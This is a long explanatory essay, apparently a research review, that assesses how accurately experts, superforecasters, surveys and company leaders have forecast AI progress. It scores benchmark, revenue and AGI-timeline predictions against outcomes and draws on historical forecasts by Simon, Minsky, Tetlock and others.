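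The September paper has a similar limitation, because people choose whether to put their names to a warning. Several of its 22 authors work at organisations that exist to study or reduce the risks of advanced AI. Four list an AI company among their affiliations, and Stan adds that a fifth, Dawn Song, is also a vice-president at Meta. The author list shows that some eminent researchers take an intelligence explosion seriously, but not how many do.

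Pressures at universities may discourage academics from giving early dates, just as working at an AI company may discourage people from giving late ones. One academic told Field and colleagues that a researcher who raises the subject risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", and a company researcher said that academics fear losing funding. A professor said scepticism is part of academic culture, where people take a lack of criticism as a sign of ignorance.

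Individual sceptics have interests too. LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 to start a company that builds the kind of AI he considers better than language models, so he gains if investors lose faith in them. Marcus has been known for years as a critic of neural networks, and Narayanan and Kapoor wrote a book called *AI Snake Oil*. Any of them would be embarrassed to admit a mistake. These interests don't refute the sceptics' arguments, just as Amodei's shares don't refute his.

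### What people inside the companies know

Researchers at AI companies have evidence that outsiders lack. One former company researcher told Field and colleagues that staff remember earlier arguments that progress would stop and have seen them proved wrong. According to *When AI Builds AI*, by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, outsiders know little about how far AI has automated AI research because they depend on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies".

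An insider's view is more useful the longer companies keep their models private. OpenAI tested GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. Seeing a model six months early helps a lot with a forecast for 2027 but hardly at all with one for 2040. This lead may be getting longer, since half of the 20 interviewees who gave a clear answer expected companies to keep models that can do AI research for internal use, while only a fifth expected a public release.

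People at AI companies disagree with each other even though they see the newest models. One company researcher rejected what he called an "all or nothing" view of AI self-improvement and expected gradual change. Their inside knowledge is also mostly about what AI can do, so someone who trains models may know no more than anyone else about how quickly hospitals or law firms will use them.

The interviews are a limited guide to either group. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and interviewed 25, ten of whom they recruited through personal contacts and recommendations. They also used Anthropic's model Claude to sort the interviewees' positions into categories.

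### What the experts agree on

These experts have a rough consensus about the direction of AI. Nearly all expect substantial further progress, admit wide uncertainty, and give earlier dates for AGI than researchers typically gave a decade ago. They disagree about when AGI will arrive, whether present methods are enough to reach it, how fast AI will spread through the economy, and how dangerous it is.

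In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint article in the magazine *Asterisk* with three of the people who wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, including Kokotajlo and Lifland. The two groups hold opposing views, but they agreed that AI would be at least as important as the internet and that models would soon reach the top scores on most existing tests, yet might still fail at ordinary tasks. They also agreed that a much stronger form of AGI, if companies built and deployed it soon, would not be a normal technology. They still disagreed about whether companies would do so soon.

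The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, is the nearest thing to an agreed text. Bengio chaired it, more than 100 experts contributed, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated its advisory panel. The report says that progress up to 2030 could slow down, continue at about the present rate, or accelerate sharply if AI begins to speed up AI research, but it doesn't say how likely each outcome is. Almost everyone in the debate could accept this, but it gives little help to someone deciding whether to retrain. Bengio also co-signed the much bolder September paper. According to Exame, that paper says the newest systems are probably approaching the tipping point.

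Disagreement about the danger is just as wide. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), 272 experts estimated the chance of catastrophic harm by late 2030 if governments and companies take no new precautions. Harm counted as catastrophic if it caused, for example, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. The experts gave 18 of 24 types of risk at least a 10% chance of reaching that level, with harm from dangerous AI capabilities at 21.5%. LEAP's experts put the chance of an AI-driven disaster by 2035 at only about 31%, although their question had a much lower threshold for deaths and a later deadline. Saeri's experts may have counted losses that build up gradually, which would explain part of the difference. Saeri and colleagues caution that their figures describe what experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies.

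The ESPAI answers on extinction or disempowerment show a similar spread, and the commentator Richard Hanania concludes from it, in a post sponsored by the AI company Mechanize, that the field "can't agree on anything". One of his readers replied that a 2% chance of extinction and a 17% chance justify much the same policy of reducing the risk. People who disagree about a probability can sometimes still agree on what to do.

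In climate science, the consensus is based on models that researchers have checked. Zeke Hausfather and colleagues compared 17 projections of global temperature, from models published between 1970 and 2007, with what happened afterwards. Fourteen matched the observed warming once the researchers allowed for differences between the assumed and actual levels of greenhouse gases and other influences. Nobody can run such a test on AGI forecasts yet, and CSET considers the existing evidence insufficient even to forecast how far AI will automate AI research.

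Sarma and colleagues find it somewhat reassuring that surveys, forecasting platforms and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates. They describe these methods as independent, which would make the agreement more convincing. But the people who answer surveys, enter forecasts and choose model inputs have all watched the same product launches, and many follow METR's chart. If ten experts name 2028 after looking at that chart, their agreement is much weaker evidence than ten separate findings would be.

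## Forecasts about AI that have been scored

Hundreds of people have made shorter-range AI forecasts whose deadlines have passed, so these can be scored, unlike a forecast of AGI for 2035. Most are about benchmarks, the standard sets of problems that researchers use to compare models. Fewer are about revenue, risks or how much work AI would take over.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) scores the early results of the largest forecasting tournament on threats to humanity's survival. Between June and October 2022, 169 superforecasters and specialists answered 172 questions about AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change, and tried to change one another's minds. By mid-2025, 38 questions had resolved. The table shows the probability each group gave to the result that AI later achieved.

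| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exams in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

If we treat the MATH result as a yes-or-no event, the experts' Brier score is (0.214 − 1)² = 0.62 and the superforecasters' is (0.093 − 1)² = 0.82. On the Olympiad question, the scores are 0.84 and 0.95. All four are far worse than 0.25, the score for answering 50%.

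The superforecasters were clearly too cautious about AI, but the table makes the evidence for this look stronger than it is, because these four misses share a cause. Language models improved faster than expected, which pushed up all four results. If the questions were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply about a 3 in 100,000 chance of all four results happening. If the four always happened together or not at all, the chance could be as high as 2.3%.

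On the full set of 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports that both groups were too optimistic about green technology, the experts more so. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. The experts may have been more accurate on AI partly because specialists tend to expect fast progress in their own field, which would also explain why they were further off on hydrogen.

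Both groups did much better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. Many of the questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly, which suits both rules. The median of all the participants' answers was more accurate by about one standard deviation, but it still did not beat extending the trend.

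### Benchmark scores since 2021

In August 2021, the research group of Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, launched a contest in which forecasters on the platform Hypermind predicted the best scores on four benchmarks for June of each year from 2022 to 2025. Steinhardt's *AI forecasting one year in* (2022) reports that the forecasters predicted 12.7% on MATH for 2022, and the best model scored 50.3%. On MMLU they predicted 57.1%, and the best model scored about 68%. Both results were far outside the range they had considered likely. Steinhardt also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting team he chose for its good record, to predict the MATH score for 2026. The 2022 score was already at about the 75th percentile of the team's forecast for 2026.

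The MATH result came out on the day the forecasts resolved. The previous record was about 7%, so with a deadline one day earlier, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. Whether forecasters look too cautious or too bold can therefore depend on the exact resolution date.

Forecasters overestimated progress on one of the four benchmarks, which tests whether a model can still recognise pictures that someone has subtly altered to fool it. They expected a score of 70.4%, and the best model scored somewhat lower. A business that wants to rely on AI needs this reliability under attack as well as ability under normal conditions.

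The next round of forecasts was more accurate. Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) scores his own forecasts and those of others. The 2023 result on MATH, 69.6%, fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and the result on MMLU fell at the 66th. Metaculus did slightly better than he did, while the Hypermind forecasters again set their MMLU forecast far too low. Steinhardt thinks experts did better than he had expected partly because they now gave formal forecasts with some money at stake, whereas he had previously judged them by hallway conversations. This is a reason to give an expert's passing remark in an interview less weight than the same expert's answer in a tournament.

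The researchers in the first ESPAI survey, in 2016, appear to have done very well. They gave 90% intervals for when AI would reach various milestones, such as writing a high-school history essay. Among the milestones that had come due, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* finds only one clear miss, which was beating people at the video game *Angry Birds*. But wide intervals are easy to hit, and 90% intervals that almost never miss may be too wide. The second survey, in 2022, also tempered the essay's admiration for the first group. The 2023 survey's forecasts for a payment-processing site and a hit song do not come due until 2028.

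By 2025, some forecasters were predicting benchmark scores quite accurately. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, by the research group Epoch AI, scores a survey by the website AI Digest in which 421 people made forecasts around the start of 2025 for the end of that year. Most respondents with experience in AI had five years or less, and half of all respondents expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030.

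| Measure | Level when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
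| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

Two of the five benchmark forecasts were almost exactly right. The forecast for Cybench was the furthest off. Epoch AI suspects that many respondents did not extend the existing trend, based on the reasons they wrote. Some also expected companies to avoid publishing high hacking scores because they might attract scrutiny.

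SWE-bench Verified is the clearest case of forecasters expecting too much, but flaws in the benchmark may partly explain the shortfall. Epoch AI doubted this because earlier checks had found errors in only 5% to 10% of the problems. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, OpenAI later audited 138 of the 500 problems and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, so a model that solved everything correctly might score only about 84%. A forecast of 88% would then have been nearly impossible to meet, and the shortfall is weak evidence of how fast AI was improving.

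The hard coding test on which LEAP's experts were too cautious is part of LiveCodeBench Pro. The median expert expected the top score to reach 33% by the end of 2030, but a model reached it soon after the survey closed in December 2025. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary pointed out that the test contained only 15 problems. The new model solved five, and earlier models had solved three between them, so the higher score reflects only a few more solved problems.

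In spring 2026 the panel also forecast the longest task that a model would complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. When the survey opened, the longest was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that METR measured 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos before the survey closed. METR's later figure of about 40 hours for GPT-6 Astra is for 50% success. If the ratio between Astra's 50% and 80% figures is the same as for Claude Opus 4.5, its 80% figure is about 3.7 hours. All three medians were therefore probably too low, though perhaps not by much.

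Another LEAP question asked when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, the institute's own test of forecasting skill. According to Good Judgment, the median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2033. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically level with superforecasters. They have not yet beaten them, and the institute last collected superforecasters' answers in 2024, so it has to estimate how they would have done on newer questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the systems are being compared with superforecasters' past performance rather than with superforecasters competing now. On Metaculus, professional forecasters have beaten the best custom bots in every season so far. But when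 the site asked whether bots would do well in one of its own forecasting cups, the professionals put the chance at 0.7% and the bots put it at 81%. The bots did do well, and the professionals had relied too much on the bots' poor early rankings.

### Revenue, risk and usefulness

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has suggested that AI becomes more impressive at the speed that people with short timelines predict, but more useful only at the speed that people with long timelines predict. Epoch AI thinks the 2025 survey mostly supports him, with one large exception. The forecasters expected the three companies' revenue to reach $16 billion, but it reached almost twice that.

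Part of this error came from an outdated starting figure. The survey gave OpenAI's revenue for August 2024, and by December the companies' combined revenue was already about $6.4 billion. But many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, and even tripling $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion. Actual revenue grew almost fivefold. The respondents expected unusually fast AI progress and still underestimated how much customers would pay for it. Revenue is an imperfect measure of usefulness, since a company may pay for a tool that saves it nothing, but it is better evidence of demand than a benchmark score.

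Some respondents, however, overestimated public concern. They expected job losses and safety fears to make technology a leading political issue in 2025, but hardly any more Americans named it as one than before.

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings for its models. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that the rating for cybersecurity would rise, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose, giving Brier scores of 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49. The average of 0.26 is slightly worse than the score for answering 50% each time. Three questions are too few to judge anyone's skill, but the weapons forecast is another case where a real danger came sooner than forecasters expected. Many had doubted that a model could meaningfully help people without expert training.

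The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review that ends with predictions for the following year, has a longer record. It counts 33 of its 69 predictions from 2018 to 2025 as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong. In an analysis of the predictions made up to 2024, which counted partly correct ones as half, the report scored 75% on what companies would do and 63% on research, but only 38% on both investment and geopolitics. Many of the misses were events that happened later than predicted. In 2018, for example, the report predicted that within a year access to Asian chipmakers would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China. This had happened by 2022. The authors grade their own predictions and do not attach probabilities, so nobody can check their calibration. Their record suggests that an informed person can correctly predict where AI is heading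 but still get the year wrong.

### *AI 2027* so far

*AI 2027* made unusually specific predictions, and its authors graded those for 2025 themselves.

| Prediction in *AI 2027* | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue of $18 billion | About $20 billion (OpenAI) |
| Leading company worth $500 billion in June 2025 | OpenAI reached this by October 2025 |
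| Leading company 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals | 0 to 2 months |

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) estimates that measurable quantities advanced at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. At that pace, the AI takeoff that the scenario places in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, or about a year later if growth in computing power and research staff slows as the group expects. The group judged most of its qualitative predictions to be on pace, including one that AI agents sold as personal assistants would struggle to find users.

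The 65% depends on how they averaged the predictions. They grouped them by subject because seven of the 15 were about computing power. Without the grouping, the mean is 75% and the median 84%. The grade for the time horizon also depends on the forecast used for comparison. It was on pace with a central version of their April 2025 model, but moved at only two thirds of the speed predicted in a graph they had published with an error in it.

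The forecast of AI's contribution to software research received a low grade, mostly because the authors now think AI was helping less in early 2025 than they had believed. They lowered their estimate partly because a METR experiment found that experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI tools. One of the graders wrote on the blog Second Thoughts that the revision affected the estimated size of the speed-up more than its rate of growth.

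The predictions for the end of 2026 are nearly due. The model implied that AI would by then complete tasks of about three working weeks with 80% success. In November, METR estimated that GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks of one working week with only 50% success. Unless METR's estimate is badly wrong, the prediction was too high by a factor of more than three.

The scenario also predicted that AI would make software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. Redwood Research's *My picture of the present in AI* (2026) put the speed-up in research engineering alone at around 1.4 times at the start of the year, rising to 1.6 times at OpenAI and Anthropic within months. METR's later assessment of Anthropic implies that AI made overall progress about 1.7 times as fast. These figures measure different things, and METR's rests on a guess about causes, but they are close enough to 1.9 that the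 prediction, which looked poor in early 2026, may turn out nearly right.

*AI 2027* is a scenario, not a median forecast, so it would be unfair to treat every shortfall as an error. One of its authors wrote in a comment on *My AI predictions for 2027* that the scenario was roughly his 80th percentile for speed, so he gave about a four in five chance that events would move more slowly.

### Predictions by company leaders and other insiders

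In March 2025 Amodei told an audience at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, that AI might write 90% of code within three to six months and essentially all of it within twelve. Fourteen months later, Anthropic said that AI wrote more than 80% of its approved code. The twelve-month forecast had therefore not come true on time, even at one of the companies that use AI most. But the share at Anthropic had been a few per cent in January 2025, so someone who expected little change there would have been much further off than Amodei.

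The same year, Anthropic predicted that "powerful AI" would arrive by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives this a probability of around 6% and criticises the company's confidence, but credits it for making a prediction at all. It says the prediction will be clearly false if, by the start of July 2027, AI obviously can't do any of several things that Anthropic's description implies, such as automating most white-collar work that people can do remotely.

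Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that AI could do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum graded the essay two years later in *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), with much of the research done by Claude. Investment had grown even faster than Aschenbrenner expected, but AI revenue was well short of the figure he gave, about $100 billion a year. Freely downloadable models, which he predicted would fade away, were three to six months behind the best private ones. The scorecard left the prediction about AI researchers open because nobody had shown AI doing research from start to finish without help.

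People inside the industry have sometimes expected AI to take over work sooner than it did, as others did with driverless cars. But the evidence for this as a general rule is thin, and some of it is already out of date. In January 2026 one forecaster (*Hurtling through 2026*, 2026) predicted how long a software task AI would be able to complete by the end of the year, and by early March the prediction was clearly too low. The same person had predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal, and by summer thought this was probably wrong too, although the case was less clear. The rule that forecasters underestimate progress on benchmarks has also weakened. They badly underestimated it in 2021 and 2022, but by 2025 the ones who followed AI closely were roughly right on average.

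Model builders have made the same kind of error as survey respondents, and a forecast can be far too late even when most of its inputs are right. Ajeya Cotra's influential 2020 model of AI timelines predicted spending and the price of computing power fairly well. But it assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year, and they improved by about 200%, according to a retrospective by Scott Alexander quoted in a reader's comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. Over five years, algorithms become about 3.7 times as efficient at the assumed rate and 243 times as efficient at 200% a year.

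### Whether accurate forecasters agree about the long run

In two studies, forecasters' short-range accuracy had little relation to their long-range views, so readers can't settle long-range questions by adopting the views of the most accurate forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute compared the accuracy of participants in the 2022 tournament with the probabilities they gave for catastrophes by 2100, and the correlations were all close to zero. In the 2025 survey, people who expected HLMI by 2030 were about as accurate as people who expected it later. The second group did slightly better, but the difference could easily be chance.

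People can agree on next year's benchmark scores but disagree about what they mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize. Lifland expected AGI in around 2031 at the time, while Erdil has argued that it is decades away, largely because he puts less weight on benchmarks as a measure of progress towards it. Even if both had predicted every score in the 2025 survey perfectly, the results would not have shown which of them was right about AGI.

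There are also so few scored forecasts that only a strong relationship would show up. Most of the tournament's 38 questions were not about AI, and most of the AI questions covered three years or less. None of the scored forecasts covers a period in which AI replaced a large share of workers or did most of its own research, so we can't tell from them who would forecast such a period well.

More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. If he has, the experts will have given the outcome nine times the probability that the superforecasters did. If he hasn't, the superforecasters will have given it only about 1.09 times the probability that the experts did (99% against 91%), which is almost no reason to prefer either group.

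## The longer record of expert forecasts

Most scored AI forecasts looked no more than three or four years ahead. Evidence about longer ranges has to come from older predictions about AI and from other fields, where researchers have checked decades-old expert forecasts. Some of the old AI predictions were as overoptimistic as people remember, but later writers have exaggerated others, and the best-known study of the old predictions contains a spreadsheet error.

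### Simon and Newell's four predictions

On 14 November 1957 Herbert Simon, who later won the Nobel Prize in economics, spoke at a banquet for operations researchers in Pittsburgh. He had written the talk with Allen Newell, and the two had helped build a program that could prove mathematical theorems. In *Heuristic Problem Solving*, Simon and Newell (1958) predicted that computers would do four things within ten years. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes the four predictions from the published text.

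| Prediction for 1967 | What happened | Years after the talk |
|---|---|---|
| A computer is world chess champion | IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 | About 40 |
| A computer discovers and proves an important new theorem | A program solved the Robbins problem in 1996 | 39 |
| A computer writes music that critics find of considerable aesthetic value | No agreed date | Unclear |
| Most theories in psychology take the form of programs or statements about them | Has not happened | – |

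Only the chess prediction has a clear outcome. When the theorem prediction came true depends on what counts as an important theorem. *Robbins Algebras Are Boolean* (McCune, 1996) reports that a program called EQP solved the Robbins problem, an algebra question that grew out of work published in 1933, without human help. *The Mechanization of Mathematics* treats the prediction as having come true on 10 December 1996, when the New York Times ran a front-page story about the result. But few people outside algebra had heard of the problem.

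On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. It is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and a day later the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. The proof runs to about 17 million lines, and Rubinstein's explanation for human readers, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), is so far only partly complete. A strict judge might say the second prediction came true only in 2026, 69 years after the talk, or might object that a mathematician and a computer found the proof together.

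In a 1998 email exchange about the talk, *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), Simon called the predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again. That is a fair description of two of the four if the dates don't matter, but they matter a great deal to anyone making plans. A person who was 25 in 1957 and expected the chess champion to be a computer by the time they were 35 would have been close to retirement when it happened.

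### Minsky and the other early optimists

In 1970, the magazine *Life* quoted Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, as saying that a machine would match the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. The deadline passed in 1978, and people have cited the quotation ever since as proof that AI researchers can't forecast. But Minsky denied saying it. Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, checked the original sources and found many reasons to distrust the article. Its author called Alan Turing "Ronald" and claimed that a Stanford robot could explore the moon for months, although the robot could barely travel down a straight corridor.

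Minsky's own writing was less extreme but still too optimistic. In 1967 he expected the problem of creating artificial intelligence to be "substantially solved" within a generation, which would have meant the 1990s. By 1981 he was quoting his colleague John McCarthy's estimate of four to 400 years, which is hard to dispute but too wide a range to use for planning.

Simon's most quoted line, from 1960, is that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do. Muehlhauser points out that in the same passage Simon expected people to keep an economic advantage in rough manual work and in services where customers want to deal with a person. Simon was not forecasting mass unemployment, but his claim about what machines could do had proved wrong by 1980. The mathematician I. J. Good, who first described an intelligence explosion, made less ambiguous forecasts. In 1962 he guessed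 that the explosion would come in 1978. In 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine" around 1994, give or take ten years. His date moved 16 years later in the eight years between the two forecasts.

These prominent men were not typical. In 1972 Donald Michie asked British and American computer scientists when computers would show intelligence at the adult human level. (Muehlhauser counts 67 respondents, and Katja Grace counts 63.) By Muehlhauser's figures, 27% said within 20 years, 32% said 20 to 50 years and 42% said more than 50. The median answer was 50 years, or 2022. Grace (2015) found in *Michie and overoptimism* that this was further away than the medians of almost all later surveys. Michie seems to have offered only five options, so some people who meant 35 years may have ticked 50. Even so, a reader in 1972 who ignored the magazine and trusted the survey would have had a much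 better idea of the next few decades.

Other data show the same difference between public statements and surveys. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* looks at six public predictions made before 1980. All six put human-level AI less than 30 years away, the median for predictions from all periods. If the early predictors had been no more optimistic than the rest, the chance of all six falling below the median would be one in 64. Six is a very small sample, and people who expect something dramatic are more likely to say so in public, a bias that probably also affects today's interviews and essays.

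Researchers also learned from the early failures. According to Muehlhauser, few experts talked about human-level AI as a medium-term prospect after about 1973. The next boom, in the early 1980s, was mainly about expert systems, which handled narrow commercial tasks. One such system configured customers' orders for the computer maker DEC, saving it an estimated $40 million a year. The popular belief that AI researchers have promised human-level machines "in twenty years" ever since the 1950s is therefore wrong about a large part of the field's history.

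### Driverless cars

In September 2012 Google co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would be able to use driverless cars within five years. Ford announced in August 2016 that it would have a car without a steering wheel or pedals in ride-hailing service by 2021. A month later John Zimmer, the president of Lyft, predicted that self-driving cars would provide most of the company's rides within five years. In 2019 Elon Musk expected more than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road the following year.

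Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020, about three years after Brin's deadline. Ford and Volkswagen closed their joint self-driving company, Argo AI, in 2022. Tesla began a small robotaxi service in Austin in 2025, at first with an employee in each car. By early 2026 Waymo was selling several hundred thousand rides a week in a few American cities, while people still drove most of Lyft's cars.

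Brin was off by a few years about when the technology would work somewhere. Zimmer was off by much more because he was forecasting how widely people would use it. To spread, a service has to map each city, satisfy its regulators, pay for a fleet and deal with rare situations on the road. Hinton made a similar mistake in 2016, when he predicted the future of radiologists from what AI could do with an image.

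The driverless-car forecasts also had better evidence than Simon and Newell's, since Google's cars had already driven hundreds of thousands of miles when Brin spoke. But as Karpathy learned at Tesla, a working prototype is little help in predicting how long the last improvements in reliability will take. This counts against forecasts that go straight from an impressive demonstration of an AI agent to the year it replaces an employee. It counts less against forecasts about writing software, where the only loss from a failed attempt is usually the time it takes to run it again.

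### The study of 95 predictions

In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) tried to assess AI forecasts using data instead of anecdotes. Two researchers searched the literature for them and collected 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, using the midpoint when a predictor gave a range. If the prediction was for something slightly weaker or stronger than human-level AI, he used its date unchanged.

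The predictions often differed by fifty years. About a third gave a date 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Armstrong and Sotala reported almost the same share for 62 "experts" (34%) and 33 "non-experts" (39%), and concluded that the experts added nothing. Their test also gave little support to the joke that predictors expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

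The finding about experts is a mistake, though people still repeat it. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data had no column recording who was an expert. It had a column for how each person had justified the prediction, and one possible entry was "expert authority", which someone had apparently read as "expert". Ray Kurzweil, Rodney Brooks and I. J. Good were therefore counted as experts for some predictions and non-experts for others, depending on whether they had given reasons. Armstrong and Sotala both agree that the finding rests on an error.

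Armstrong then regrouped the predictions by the predictor's field. The first two columns of figures below are his. The medians cover predictions made since 2000 and come from AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions*.

| Group | AI within 10 to 25 years | AI more than 75 years away | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 2051 |
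| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 2031 |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% | 2101 |

The median forecasts of experts and outsiders therefore differed by half a century. People who already expect AGI soon are more likely to work on it, so this difference doesn't show that the experts are right.

Armstrong and Sotala also argued that recent predictions were probably bad, but AI Impacts explains why the comparison behind this argument is misleading. Fifteen of the 95 predictions had already failed, and these looked much like the whole set in how far ahead they reached. Suppose that in 1985 ten people had predicted AI in 15 years and ten others had predicted it in 50. By 2012 only the first ten could have failed, regardless of how well they had reasoned. Most failed predictions are therefore short-range, so a resemblance to them shows only that the newer predictions are short-range too.

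Predictors before and after 2000 put AI a similar number of years away. As with the Metaculus dates, the passing of time alone can cause this suspicious-looking pattern. Someone who believes AI has a 3.4% chance of arriving in any given year, and who learns nothing new, will always give a median about 20 years away. A median that stayed 20 years away while the evidence changed a great deal would be hard to defend.

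The sample also includes several people more than once. According to Muehlhauser, about 70% of the predictions come from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists who emerged in the 1990s, and people one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012. The 95 predictions therefore represent far fewer than 95 independent opinions, with hardly any from the 1970s and 1980s.

### Political experts and the tournaments

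The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran the longest study of expert forecasting. From the mid-1980s until 2003, he asked 284 experts to forecast events such as elections, wars and changes in growth. All of them made their living from political and economic commentary or advice. For most questions, they estimated how likely something was to increase, decrease or stay about the same. They gave more than 80,000 probabilities in total.

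In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock reports that experts' forecasts were about as accurate on average as giving each of three possible outcomes an equal chance. Simple rules that extended the recent trend did better. About 15% of the events the experts called impossible happened, and about a quarter of those they called certain did not. Specialists were no more accurate in their own subject than well-read outsiders. Experts who drew on many ideas and doubted themselves did better than those who relied on one big theory. The experts whom journalists quoted most tended to do worse, which is a reason to be wary of a view of AI that comes mainly from famous experts.

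Tetlock's later work was more encouraging. Between 2011 and 2015 a US intelligence research agency ran a tournament with about 500 questions, most of which resolved within a year. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led the winning team, which recruited thousands of volunteers and identified the superforecasters among them. Participants gave numerical probabilities, changed them as news came in, and saw their Brier scores. About an hour's training in probability improved accuracy by roughly 10%. *Superforecasting* (2015), which Tetlock wrote with Dan Gardner, reports that superforecasters were more accurate 300 days before an event than ordinary participants at 100 days.

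Skill roughly tripled how far ahead people could forecast well, but only from 100 days to 300. Tetlock and Gardner also write that the accuracy of the experts in the first study fell towards chance by about five years out. A superforecaster's estimate for 2045 may still be the best available, since superforecasters are practised at weighing evidence, but they earned that title on much shorter-range forecasts.

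Forecast accuracy falls faster on some subjects than on others. For a 2023 paper on slowly changing features of world politics, Tetlock and colleagues scored expert forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 for the following 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons but not which borders would change, and accuracy on borders fell faster over time. A nuclear programme takes years and leaves visible signs, while a state can break up within months. Building a very large data centre is also slow and visible, but a new training method can appear quickly.

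### Technology forecasts checked decades later

In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by the year 2000. In 2002 Richard Albright asked eight experts to judge the list. The experts worked in a range of scientific fields, in industry and universities. They found that fewer than half of the innovations had arrived on time, so Kahn and Wiener were overconfident in calling them all very likely. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, considered Albright's method reasonable enough not to repeat the exercise.

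About 80% of the forecasts on computers and communications were correct, compared with less than half in other fields. Albright attributed the difference to computing's steady trend of rising performance and falling cost, which forecasters could extend. The forecasts of machine intelligence that Simon, Minsky and Good made in the same years did not hold up, although forecasts of the hardware and its ordinary uses did.

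Shannon Fye, Carie Mullins and two colleagues compared technology forecasts from many sources in 2013. Of the nine features they tested, only the forecasting method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Forecasts over shorter periods were more accurate, and quantitative methods did better than judgement. Experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when. Simon's record fits this pattern quite well. The forecast dates were about as likely to be too late as too early, which is evidence against the assumption that technologists are always too optimistic.

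Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti reached a more favourable conclusion in 2018. They had expert assessors compare 1990s forecasts of military technology in about 2020 with what armed forces had by then. The forecasts were quite accurate overall, even 20 to 30 years ahead. Forecasts about collecting and processing information were much more accurate than those about weapons and other technology with physical effects.

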